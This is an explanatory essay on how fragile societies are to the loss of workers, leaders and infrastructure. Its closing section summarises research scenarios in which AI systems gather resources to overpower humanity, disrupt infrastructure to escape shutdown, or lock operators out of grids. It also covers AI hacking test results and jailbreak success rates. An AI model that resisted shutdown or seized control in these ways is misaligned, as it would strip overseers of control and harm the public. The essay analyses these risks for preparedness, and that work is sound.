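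In other emergencies, healthy people have stayed away from work. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute this largely to fear of infection. Liberia recorded fewer than 11,000 cases in a population of more than 4 million, or about a quarter of 1%. If a future disease were as frightening as Ebola and as widespread as COVID-19, absence could be far higher than in 2020. That possibility is the best argument for taking Huff's 25% seriously, even though the COVID-19 figures were much lower.

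### Protecting the people who have to go to work

People are more likely to go to work if they believe they will be safe there. Mulhall and colleagues therefore estimated how many good respirators the country would need. They considered only reusable or powered ones, because ordinary disposable masks might not be enough against a disease much more contagious than COVID-19.

| American supply and need | Best estimate | 90% range |
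|---|---|---|
| Respirators for all vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| In government, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| Including those held by manufacturers, shops and other workplaces | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |
| Needed by the workers who would make and deliver more respirators | 0.27 million | 0.11–0.66 million |

Even if officials could collect every respirator in the third row, they would have only about a fifth of what vital workers need. But the national stockpile alone probably holds enough to protect the people who would make more respirators (last row), so production could continue while other workers waited.

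These figures are rough because manufacturers keep their production data confidential, so the researchers had to infer stocks from market reports and old surveys. But the gap is so large that moderate errors would not close it.

Closing the gap in respirators in advance would not be very expensive. Mulhall and colleagues put the price of a simple reusable respirator at $25 to $50, so 33 million would cost roughly $0.8 to $1.7 billion, excluding storage and replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that federal agencies, and organisations that receive federal money for emergency preparedness, keep at least one for every critical employee.

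In an April 2026 version of their study, Mulhall and colleagues recommend several other measures for a country that has not prepared. Employers could clean workplace air and change shift patterns so that fewer people meet. Governments could move respirators from businesses that can close to those that can't. They could also address the reasons people come to work ill, and plan how to meet basic needs if services fail anyway.

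The researchers also suggest housing workers on site. Some energy companies did this successfully on a small scale during COVID-19, but larger attempts may go badly. *Protecting against vital worker shortages*, a summary of the same research, mentions the protests that followed when a factory in China locked in its 200,000 employees. It recommends good housing and high pay so that people choose to stay. Many workers would still want to be with their families, and planning is unlikely to change that completely.

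### Why a share of workers is not a number of people

These estimates suggest that losing 25% of workers could cause food shortages, but nothing in the research supports the idea that losing a few particular people would do the same. The 25% is an average across an entire industry with millions of employees, and a quarter of America's 55 million essential workers is almost 14 million people. The models also treat workers as quantities of labour, not as individuals, so they cannot predict the effect of losing any one person.

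Employers can also cover for absent staff by training people to do each other's jobs, as Mulhall and colleagues recommend. Suppose ten people know how to do a certain job, and at least four must be available. If each has a 25% chance of being absent, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than four are available is about 1 in 285. With a 40% chance of absence, it rises to about 1 in 18. Training five more people would lower it to about 1 in 500, even if the chance of absence stayed at 40%.

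In an epidemic the risk would be higher than this, because colleagues infect one another and their absences would not be independent. That is a good reason to keep shifts apart. But the example shows that the same rate of absence can be dangerous in one organisation and manageable in another.

Retired staff are another reserve. In March 2020 the health services of England and Wales asked about 65,000 retired clinical staff to come back, and thousands offered within days. Some were old enough to be at high risk from Covid-19, so this reserve is probably least useful in a pandemic. More of them could help after a storm or a long blackout.

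Organisations can also do less by postponing routine maintenance, paperwork and new projects for weeks, and customers can put up with slower service. Mulhall and colleagues' low figure of 14 million vital workers depends on this. But that figure was meant for three months, and some postponed work would eventually become urgent, as in Jackson, where the pipes had gone without proper maintenance for years.

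The fragility side reasonably replies that some skills take years to learn. An organisation that has lost too many people with such a skill is much like a utility waiting for a new transformer. Most people who miss work in a pandemic recover and return within weeks, but those who die have to be replaced, and someone has to train their replacements. Employers can do that training cheaply in normal times, but during an emergency the people who know the work best will be too busy doing it to teach others.

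## Whether losing its leaders disables a government

Most essential workers have colleagues who can do much the same job, but a country has only one head of government. If losing that person left the country unable to govern itself, the smallest number of targets needed to disable a society would be one. Security scholars use the term "leadership decapitation" for killing or capturing the leaders of a state or armed group. It could disable a society only if nobody else could make the leaders' decisions for months, or if officials and the public refused to obey anyone who tried.

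### Nuclear command in the Cold War

In "Nuclear Decapitation" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1981–82), the American political scientist John Steinbruner argued that fewer than 100 of the Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear weapons, and probably only 50, could end coherent command of American nuclear forces. Individual submarine and bomber crews might still retaliate, but nobody could coordinate them, and this would also make the war hard to stop.

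Steinbruner's argument was about what could happen within minutes or hours. To deter an attack, a president had to be able to order a response while the attack was still going on. A successor who took office the next morning might be too late for that but could still run a government. Waterworks, hospitals and local councils can operate without a president's orders. Fifty nuclear explosions would also do terrible harm to the population, which the Cold War studies of economic damage examined but his article did not.

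Blair, in *Strategic Command and Control*, traced three decades of American attempts to make nuclear command less vulnerable and described the weaknesses that remained. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that other countries' nuclear command systems are becoming more vulnerable. A government that fears losing command of its weapons may take risky steps to protect them, which could lead to an arms race or even an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. Such a war could certainly disable a society, but mainly through the destruction it caused rather than the loss of leaders.

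### Comparing deaths with near misses

History is a poor guide to what difference a leader's death makes, because people tend to attack leaders in troubled times. Suppose that a leader's death has no effect, but that one government in five falls within a year in countries where someone tries to kill the leader, compared with one in twenty elsewhere. A researcher who compared countries whose leaders were assassinated with all other countries would find that governments fell about four times as often after an assassination. Comparing them instead with countries whose leaders narrowly survived would correctly show no effect, because one government in five would fall in both groups.

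The economists Jones and Olken made this second comparison in *Hit or Miss?* (2007), which a journal published in 2009. The comparison depends on chance determining which leaders survive. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb was due to explode, because bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin and he had to catch a train.

"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" used newspaper archives to count 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. The count excludes coups, in which the attackers want power for themselves. The paper's main comparison also excludes attempts stopped before the attack itself, leaving 251.

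Countries whose leaders died had looked much like those whose leaders survived beforehand, as they should if luck decides the outcome. Jones and Olken compared eight characteristics, including whether the country was a democracy, whether it was at war and how long the leader had been in office. Only population differed noticeably, and one such difference in eight comparisons could easily be due to chance.

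A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy within about a year if an assassination attempt killed its autocrat than if the attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the rules rather than happen through, for example, a coup. The move towards democracy was still visible ten years later but had largely faded after twenty. The assassination of a democratic leader had no detectable effect on a country's institutions.

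So a single death can change how a country is governed, at least where one person holds most of the power, but this is poor evidence that it can disable the country. A country that becomes a democracy still has a government, and later transfers of power would probably have become less orderly if assassinations usually left nobody in charge. However, the study doesn't measure public services and mostly covers the loss of one leader at a time.

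The results on war are more worrying but less certain. When a country was already in a smaller armed conflict, the leader's assassination made the conflict 33 percentage points more likely to intensify than a failed attempt did. That estimate comes from few cases, and by one of the two statistical tests it could well be due to chance. There was also weak evidence that a leader's death ended large wars sooner. A leader's death did not change the chance of a new war.

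An average like this can hide a catastrophe. Jones and Olken mention the killing of Rwanda's president in 1994, which may have set off the genocide. Its organisers used the army, militias and local officials to murder hundreds of thousands of people, and the killing was faster because much of the Rwandan state was still working.

The method measures the difference between killing a leader and failing to, so its results can also reflect the effects of failed attempts, such as a crackdown on opponents by the survivor. Jones and Olken tried to separate the effects of successful and failed attempts by comparing years with attempts to similar years without them. They found that most of the change came from the deaths, but called this analysis more speculative because attempts don't happen at random.

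### Why researchers disagree about armed groups

More studies cover terrorist and insurgent groups, and their findings conflict. The political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. (Jones and Olken's total is the same by coincidence.) She counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, which happened only 17% of the time, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Groups that had not lost a leader were more likely to collapse than those that had.

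Three years later, two other researchers reached more favourable conclusions about removing leaders. In the Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, Bryan Price, a US Army officer, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that groups were more likely to end if they lost a leader. In the Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, Patrick Johnston of RAND studied 90 campaigns against insurgents and, like Jones and Olken, compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones.

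| Study | Cases | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 losses of a leader in 96 groups | Group inactive for two years | 17% of cases |
| Price, 2012 | 207 groups, 204 losses of a leader | End of the group | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely after losing a leader |
| Johnston, 2012 | 118 attempts, 46 of them successful | Defeat of the insurgents | Almost 33% more likely than after a failed attempt |

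Part of the disagreement comes from what they counted. Price estimated that the groups lasted a little over sixteen years on average. If groups ended at a steady rate, about one in eight would end in any two-year period. Jordan (2012), reviewing both articles in *Article Review 15*, pointed out that about 30% of Price's groups ended within two years of losing a leader. That rate is much higher, so losing a leader may matter a good deal, but about 70% of the groups survived those two years.

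This doesn't explain why Jordan found that groups that kept their leaders collapsed more often. Governments may put the most effort into removing the leaders of the strongest groups, which would have lasted longer anyway. Johnston's comparison with failed attempts deals with this problem better. Jordan objected that it leaves out groups whose leaders nobody attacked, and that a group counted as "failed" may have lost other leaders earlier. Both objections are fair, but the first is less serious because groups that nobody attacked may differ from the others in many ways.

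Price found that losing a leader mattered most for new groups and had little or no effect after about twenty years. Jordan's results on age were similar. In her data, groups with fewer than 25 members collapsed after losing a leader in 54% of cases, compared with only 9% for groups with more than 10,000, as The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports.

Jordan attributes this to the bureaucracies that older and larger groups develop, with rules, offices and an agreed way to choose the next leader. She later assembled 1,276 cases for a book, which Miller reviewed in an American military journal (*Leadership Decapitation*, 2023). In the book, she argued that groups survive if they have a bureaucracy, local support, and access to money and recruits. The Palestinian group Hamas, which had all of these and also provided social services, had survived 81 attacks on its leaders.

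### Why a state is different

Almost every state is older than twenty years and employs far more than 10,000 people. If the pattern in armed groups extends to states, they should be very hard to destroy by removing their leaders. Price wrote that the tactic had "largely failed" against state regimes and drug cartels. He thought terrorist groups were unusually dependent on their leaders because they are violent, work in secret and are held together by beliefs more than by money. Secrecy discourages them from writing down how they operate, whereas government ministries keep written records of nearly all their procedures.

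Still, this is an extrapolation from organisations that do very different work. An armed group can do nothing for six months and then return, but a government that stopped paying hospitals for that long would do great harm. Some governments may also depend on their leader almost as much as a young armed group does, as in a dictatorship where one man makes every important decision and allows no obvious successor. Jones and Olken's results for autocracies also suggest this.

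Most governments protect themselves by deciding in advance who will act if someone dies. The laws and plans for this are called continuity of government. A line of succession lists who takes over an office, and in what order. Delegated powers let lower-ranking officials act without asking each time. Under a 1998 American law, for example, the senior deputy normally takes over temporarily when an official whom the Senate confirmed dies, resigns or can't work. Most daily decisions don't require a replacement, because existing laws set which pensions agencies must pay and which staff may sign for them.

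Poland had to rely on its succession rules after an air crash on 10 April 2010 killed 96 people, including the president, the governor of the central bank, the chief of the general staff, the commanders of the armed services and 18 members of parliament. The speaker of the lower house became acting president the same day, deputies took over the military commands, and voters elected a new president within three months. The prime minister, who ran most of the government, was not on the aircraft, so this was an easier test than the list of the dead suggests. But it shows that a country can fill offices quickly when everyone accepts the rules.

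### The gaps in American law

American rules are less complete. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two Washington research institutes, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, set up a Continuity of Government Commission with members from both parties. It reported on Congress in 2003 and later on the presidency. A renewed commission published reports on both subjects, starting with Congress in April 2022.

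The largest gap is in the House of Representatives. In all but five states, the governor can fill an empty Senate seat at least temporarily, but only an election can fill a House seat, and elections take time to organise. In *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*, the commission's co-chair, Shalala (2022), told a House committee that if more than half the members died, Congress would be unable to function for several months, or a very small and unrepresentative group might try to run the House unconstitutionally.

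A House rule from 2005 already allows something like this. After a catastrophe, the House can base its quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, on the number still able to attend. If only 30 could attend, 16 would be a quorum, and 9 of those could pass a bill in the House. The commission considered the rule unconstitutional and unwise and wanted the House to repeal parts of it. Courts, states and the public might not accept a law that nine people passed, even if it were legally valid.

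The commission proposed a constitutional amendment instead. Each member would list possible replacements, one of whom would serve until a special election. This would apply after any death, not only after a disaster, because it may take weeks to learn how many people have died, and people would argue over any fixed threshold. It would also stop a few deaths from changing which party controls the House. The Senate had already passed three amendments of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s.

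Members who survive but can't work are a harder problem. The commission would replace them only if the dead and incapacitated together made up more than half of a chamber, and incapacitated members could return as soon as they declared themselves able. Someone would still have to decide who counted as incapacitated. *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (Petersen, 2024), a report for Congress, lists a definition of incapacity and a timetable among the matters members would have to settle.

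The law on presidential succession could leave two people with a claim to the office. The Constitution lets Congress decide who follows the vice-president. Congress put its own leaders in the line in 1792, replaced them with the cabinet in 1886, and put them back, ahead of the cabinet, in 1947. *Our Perilous Succession Process*, by Marshall and Ornstein, who helped to create the commission, describes several problems with the 1947 law. The Constitution says the successor must be an "officer", which may exclude members of Congress. The Speaker may belong to the opposing party, which would reverse the result of the last election. And a Speaker who first declines the office can later claim it and remove the cabinet member who is acting as president.

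If the president died while the vice-president was alive but unconscious, the law would not clearly let anyone further down the line of succession take over, according to Bordewich (2026), in *Keep the Government Running*. According to Election Law Blog's summary, the renewed commission's main proposal was to return to a line made up only of cabinet members.

Congress has done very little about any of this. In 2022 a House panel considered recommending particular steps but left them to a future committee, according to Roll Call's *Congress needs to take disaster planning seriously, Modernization panel says* (2022). Bordewich, who served on the renewed commission, writes that a recent attempt to set up a joint committee stalled. The headline of Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026) described Congress as "still stalled" 25 years after the attacks.

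The harm a missing House would do is less clear. Existing laws would remain in force, the president and the courts could act, and state governments would still run most schools, roads and police. But only Congress can approve new federal spending. When it failed to fund much of the government for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, many federal staff worked without pay, and food aid for poor households was disrupted. A House without enough members could cause a longer funding gap, during an emergency that called for extra money.

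The gaps the commission identified therefore support the fragility side on one narrow point. The United States could go months without being able to pass laws, which is part of governing. But most basic services would not stop at once, and political leaders would probably improvise in a disaster, as grid operators do. Half the country might, however, regard the makeshift arrangement as a seizure of power.

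### Leaders killed or captured since 2024

Several recent conflicts have tested whether governments and large armed groups can carry on without their leaders. In each, it helps to consider military command, public services and policy separately, because one can change while the others continue.

Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the Lebanese movement Hezbollah for 32 years, in September 2024, and killed his expected successor within a week. Hezbollah had no declared leader until late October, but its fighters kept firing rockets and resisting Israeli troops until a ceasefire on 27 November. Nasrallah had promised to keep fighting until the war in Gaza ended, whereas the new leader accepted a ceasefire while it continued. The loss of its leaders probably contributed to this change, but Hezbollah had also lost thousands of fighters and much of its arsenal, so nobody can say how much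 that loss mattered. Hezbollah is a party with schools and clinics as well as an armed force, but it is not the government of Lebanon. The Lebanese state itself had no president from October 2022 until parliament elected one in January 2025, and a caretaker cabinet ran it badly in the meantime.

In June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day war with Iran by killing the chief of the Iranian general staff, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and other senior officers. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, named replacements within about a day. Iran fired missiles at Israel that same night and kept firing until the ceasefire. It also kept its nuclear policy, continuing to claim a right to enrich uranium and then suspending cooperation with United Nations inspectors. But Khamenei, who chose the replacements, was not himself killed.

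In August 2025 an Israeli strike killed the prime minister and nine ministers of the Houthi movement, which governs much of northern Yemen. The movement appointed an acting prime minister two days later and continued to attack Israel and merchant ships. This was a weak test of whether losing its leaders disables a government, because the ministers had little say over the war and the movement's leader, who did, was still alive.

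The war that began on 28 February 2026 removed that qualification. *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) notes that Iran's political system did not collapse, even though American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei and a number of senior commanders in the first hours. Later strikes killed "an entire echelon" of the political and military elite, including the security chief, Ali Larijani, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). Iran quickly replaced the dead and kept fighting, although President Trump claimed in March that the campaign had achieved "regime change". In June Iran agreed to a deal to halt the war.

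Iran's constitution gives a lost supreme leader's duties to a council of three until an assembly of clerics chooses a successor. The new leader was Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who by mid-June had still not appeared in public. His absence leaves some doubt about who was making decisions, but the government could still make them, since it negotiated an agreement. That agreement was already breaking down by 13 July, and Trump had announced that the United States would resume its blockade of Iranian ports, according to Bullis (2026), in *Vance cancels appearance in front of House Republicans*.

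Iran's case is the strongest recent evidence against the idea that removing a few leaders disables a state. Iran lost its head of state, who had held the post since 1989, and many of the people who might have replaced him, while under attack by two much stronger air forces. If governments depended on a handful of individuals, the effects would probably have been visible in Iran in the weeks after 28 February.

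The evidence on services is much thinner. New appointments and continued missile fire are easy to see from abroad, but they don't show whether Iranian clinics had medicine or pensioners received their money. Air strikes and a blockade can interrupt both even when every minister is at work, so it would be hard to blame a shortage on the loss of leaders. Iran did change, though a system of government can change a great deal without leaving the country ungoverned. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Last Supreme Leader* (2026) describes the republic in its headline as becoming a "networked organization" and suggests that the office of supreme leader may not survive its present holder.

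Venezuela is a clearer example because there was no long war that could also have affected the government. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York for trial. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, and most of his officials stayed in their posts at first. Under heavy American pressure, the new government soon opened the oil industry further to foreign companies. Policy changed within weeks, as an attacker seeking concessions would hope, but the same state went on working, so the country was not disabled.

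These cases are not a fair sample. All of the targets had fought wars or prepared for attack, and most had strong security forces that could keep order while the leadership changed. Iran had also had eight months to learn from its losses in 2025. A government that had never thought about losing its leaders might do worse.

### When nobody has a clear right to take over

Haiti did much worse after gunmen killed its president, Jovenel Moïse, in July 2021. The president of the supreme court, who might have had a claim to succeed him, had died of Covid-19 the month before. Parliament could not easily choose a replacement, because most members' terms had ended without new elections, leaving only ten senators in office. Two men claimed to be prime minister. Haiti had no elected president for at least the next four years, and armed gangs took over most of the capital.

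Haiti went years without effective government after President Moïse was killed, and people who believe that societies are fragile could reasonably cite it as an example. But the state had already been failing for a long time. Gangs controlled parts of the capital, and Moïse had been ruling by decree for more than a year, partly because there was no working parliament to stop him. His death left almost no elected officials in national office.

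Iran lost far more leaders than Haiti did, and under heavier attack, but its government was disabled less because it had a rule for replacing them and enough surviving officials to apply it. The number of leaders lost matters less than the number of people left whom the rest of the government will obey. In most states, that depends on laws and habits established long before the attack.

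## How AI changes the estimates

The attackers considered in this debate have mostly been governments with missiles or bombers, or trained groups of people. Writers on AI catastrophe ask what would change if software could do much of the attackers' work. Some also worry that an AI system might itself attack in pursuit of goals that nobody meant to give it.

These writers care about the difference between disabling a society and killing its population. An AI system that only had to stop people from organising a response could be much less capable than one that had to kill everyone, and could arrive years earlier.

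### Defeat without mass killing

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, set out a version of this idea in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He counts humanity as defeated if AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so they could win by his definition while most people were still alive.

Karnofsky estimates how many AI systems there could be if each could do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training the first one takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. With another 10³⁰ operations, the computers that trained it could run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.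 The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies until they had enough force to win.

Karnofsky's argument is about the number of attackers, and he doesn't estimate the number of targets. He mentions disabling other people's equipment as one of several ways the AI systems could win, but doesn't say how much they would have to disable. He calls human civilisation "pretty robust" because it came through two world wars without coming very close to collapse. The AI systems he describes would endanger even a robust society, so his essay is not evidence that a few strikes could bring one down.

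In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) come closer to the fragility argument. To find gaps in the American government's plans, they invented an emergency and asked how officials would detect and respond to it. In their scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research until nobody there understands what the system is doing. The system then disrupts infrastructure around the world, which makes it harder for the government to notice the danger or act against it. In another version, the system kills most human leaders.

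In both versions, the attack would mainly give the AI system more time. A government that could not act for a week might lose its only chance to shut the system down, even if power and water came back afterwards. It is therefore only partly reassuring that countries recover from blackouts, or that Iran replaced its dead leaders quickly. But a week's delay would help the system only if it could make itself impossible to shut down in that week, which requires abilities far beyond causing a blackout. Wasil and colleagues call their story "quite unlikely", but they think such emergencies are plausible enough to justify regular drills and a special response unit.

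### Why extra targets might cost an attacker little

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a more direct claim about infrastructure, arguing that power and water systems are more fragile than they look. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies AI training data. They think AI could let individuals attempt attacks that now require a government's experts, and could coordinate attacks on many targets at once. They also think attackers have the advantage, because infrastructure owners can take years to correct faults in their software and an attacker needs only one fault they have missed.

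The point about cost is easier to see with a formula. Suppose an attack costs F to prepare and a further c for each of n targets:

cost = F + n × c.

To use invented numbers, if the fixed work (F) is 20 person-years of skilled labor and each target (c) adds 5, an attack on 28 targets takes 160 person-years. If software does nine-tenths of the work on each target, c falls to 0.5 and the total falls to 34. Doubling the number of targets would then add only 14 person-years, instead of 140. The smallest number of targets could therefore become a poorer guide to safety. Raising it from 28 to 56 gives a country much more protection against human attackers than it would against attackers who needed little extra work for each target.

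An AI system that made each attempt more likely to succeed could matter more than one that only made attempts cheaper. Suppose that an attacker needs nine targets to fail together, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all nine would succeed about 0.2% of the time. If each had a 90% chance, all nine would succeed about 39% of the time.

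Real attempts would not be independent. Organisations that use the same software share its faults, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, so it is easier to hit many of them at once. But an owner who discovers an intruder can warn the others. Hendrycks and colleagues give good reasons to expect more attempts on more targets, but they don't estimate how many would have to succeed or how long the damage would last.

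### Cyberattacks on power systems so far

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computer systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly traced to a cyberattack. The companies restored power within about six hours, partly by sending staff to operate equipment by hand. In December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks.

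Neither attack came close to disabling Ukraine. When Russia later tried to wear down the country's energy system, it relied mainly on missiles and drones, although it had some of the world's most experienced hackers. That suggests explosives were better at causing lasting damage, though Ukraine's improvements to its computer security since 2015 may also explain the choice.

The cyberattack on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The weather was severe, so a loss of heat could have been deadly. But the attackers disrupted only communications, and electricity generation and heating continued, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*.

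Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, blamed the attack on a group linked to the FSB, Russia's security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed it to a different group, with moderate confidence. The attackers hit more than thirty sites in one day, the kind of coordination that AI is supposed to make easier, yet nobody lost power or heat. The attack shows that breaking into many sites is much easier than stopping what they supply. It doesn't show what would happen if thirty major substations failed, because individual wind and solar farms are small.

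The public record is also incomplete. CERT Polska (2026) needed more than three months of investigation to establish that attackers had targeted a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first, and it revealed this in August 2026. Other attacks may never have become public, and governments may be saving their best methods for a war. Cyberattacks can also destroy equipment, as the Stuxnet program did at Iran's nuclear facilities. The record is good evidence that cyberattacks have rarely caused long blackouts, but weaker evidence about what a determined government could do if it used its best methods.

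### What tests of AI hackers can measure

Researchers now test AI systems by having them attack simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the British government's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no way in left deliberately by its designers, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

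GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These results support the claim that AI is making the skilled part of an attack much cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

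The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. A setup error gave the models a head start, and unlike real companies, the simulation had no security team looking for intruders. An attacker who has to stay hidden must work more slowly and give up some options, so nobody can tell from this test how often defenders would have detected and stopped the models.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that it would beat that network at least three times in four under the same conditions. But a national grid belongs to many companies with different equipment, software and staff, and runs against one simulated network can't show how much the success rate would vary from company to company.

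The simulated network was also a company's computer network, whereas causing a blackout requires interfering with the machinery that supplies power. Other tests come closer to that. A newer version of Mythos completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the hard tasks, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Industrial systems are within reach of AI, though the published results on them are less consistent than those on company networks.

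None of these tests measures how long a service would stay down. The AI Security Institute's simulation covers only the attacker's attempt to take control of a network, whereas FERC's study of nine substations starts after the attack has succeeded. Anyone combining the two into an estimate would still need to show that control of company computers led to the loss of the substations.

The AI Security Institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, though one answer is far from a complete attack. Safeguards also do little against a government that has stolen a model and runs it on its own computers. Such a theft is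 another of the emergencies that Wasil and colleagues describe.

### AI systems need electricity too

An AI system that disabled a society might also disable itself. Its computers need electricity and cooling, its chips come from some of the world's most complicated factories, and people maintain all of it. Wasil and colleagues recognise this problem in their story, where the system has to work out how to build its own robots and chips to replace the industry it has ruined.

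Hendrycks and colleagues also treat AI projects as fragile. Their proposal for keeping the peace assumes that governments could sabotage a rival's project fairly easily, which would deter them from racing for dominance. If sabotage is that easy, an AI system would have trouble protecting itself during the disorder it had caused.

This objection applies only to a system that acts for itself and wants to keep running. A terrorist group or hostile government that used AI as a tool would not need the grid of the country it attacked. A system with copies abroad could also survive a blackout in one country. But an AI system that wanted lasting power would usually gain more from controlling a working grid than from ruining it. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems mostly behave well while they gather money and allies, and people keep building and powering more of them.

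A 2025 study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, explained the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers could not rule out extinction, but they found that causing it would be extremely hard because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. An AI system would also have to keep operating without human help, because it would still have to find the survivors after society had collapsed.

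The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that the important threshold is the loss of human control. After that, an AI system would have unlimited time to carry out its plans, so it would not matter if extinction took centuries.

RAND's result is weak evidence of how hard it would be to disable a country, because an attack that left 99% of people alive would fail as an attempt at extinction but could still stop a government from working. The Existential Risk Observatory is right to separate control from extinction, but in its reply it assumes that people who lost control would never regain it, which needs a separate argument. An AI system would have to keep interfering for years to stop people from regaining control, and the number of targets in its first attack would be weak evidence of whether it could.

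### The price of a three-month power shortage

AI could also cause a blackout without attacking anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) discuss such a case in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were specific enough to estimate an economic cost. Of these, four end in human extinction and two involve the disruption of infrastructure.

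In one of those two, American power companies hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong goal. The systems impose longer and more frequent blackouts to balance supply and demand, and some eventually stop people from intervening. The original story gives no cost, so Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They multiplied the missing electricity by an estimate of what each megawatt-hour is worth to the people who lose it.

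| Assumption | Missing electricity (million megawatt-hours) | Value of each megawatt-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of demand unmet | 82 | $10,000 | $0.82 trillion |
| 15% of demand unmet | 246 | $15,000 | $3.69 trillion |

The average is about $2.26 trillion. The appendix gives the lower cost as $0.82 billion, but the multiplication gives $0.82 trillion. Stix and colleagues classify the scenario as "bounded" loss of control, meaning that the harm is great but people can eventually contain it. They do not estimate how likely it is.

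The calculation, like a count of person-days, gives every missing megawatt-hour in a scenario the same value. A 10% shortage lasting three months would therefore cost the same as about nine days with no electricity anywhere in the United States or the European Union. The nine-day blackout would almost certainly be worse, because hospitals, water plants and telephone networks would all run out of backup power at the same time. The value per megawatt-hour comes from a study of outages in Texas lasting 8 to 16 hours, so it may not fit either case.

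A 5 to 15% shortage of electricity would be very expensive, but it would not disable either economy if operators shared out the remaining supply sensibly. Ukraine has kept governing itself through far deeper cuts. The scenario would become much more dangerous if the AI systems also stopped people from deciding who got electricity.

In the other infrastructure scenario, a security system locks out the people who run it, and the estimate ranges from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. Stix and colleagues got this range by scaling up the damage from Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria to the whole United States. The upper figure is about twenty times the lower one, so the estimate depends largely on which hurricane is used.

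Their practical advice is more useful than the prices. They recommend that organisations give an AI system only the access it needs for its task, and that they consider keeping AI out of some critical uses. This matters for the argument about concentration because a hundred power companies may own thousands of separate substations, but if they all let the same AI system run them, one fault could affect every substation.

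### Using AI for defence

AI can also help defenders. A company can run the best model against its own network, with full access and as often as it likes, and fix the faults the model finds. An attacker has to work with less information and avoid being noticed. If AI makes faults easy to find, the side that can act on them faster will gain more.

The defender will often have the advantage with a web browser that updates itself every few weeks. Power and water companies are in a worse position, because many can't easily stop their equipment to install new software and some rely on programs whose makers have gone out of business. On this point, Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument, at least until owners replace their old systems. But a company that can run its equipment by hand doesn't have to find every fault, because it can keep supplying people after an attacker gets in.

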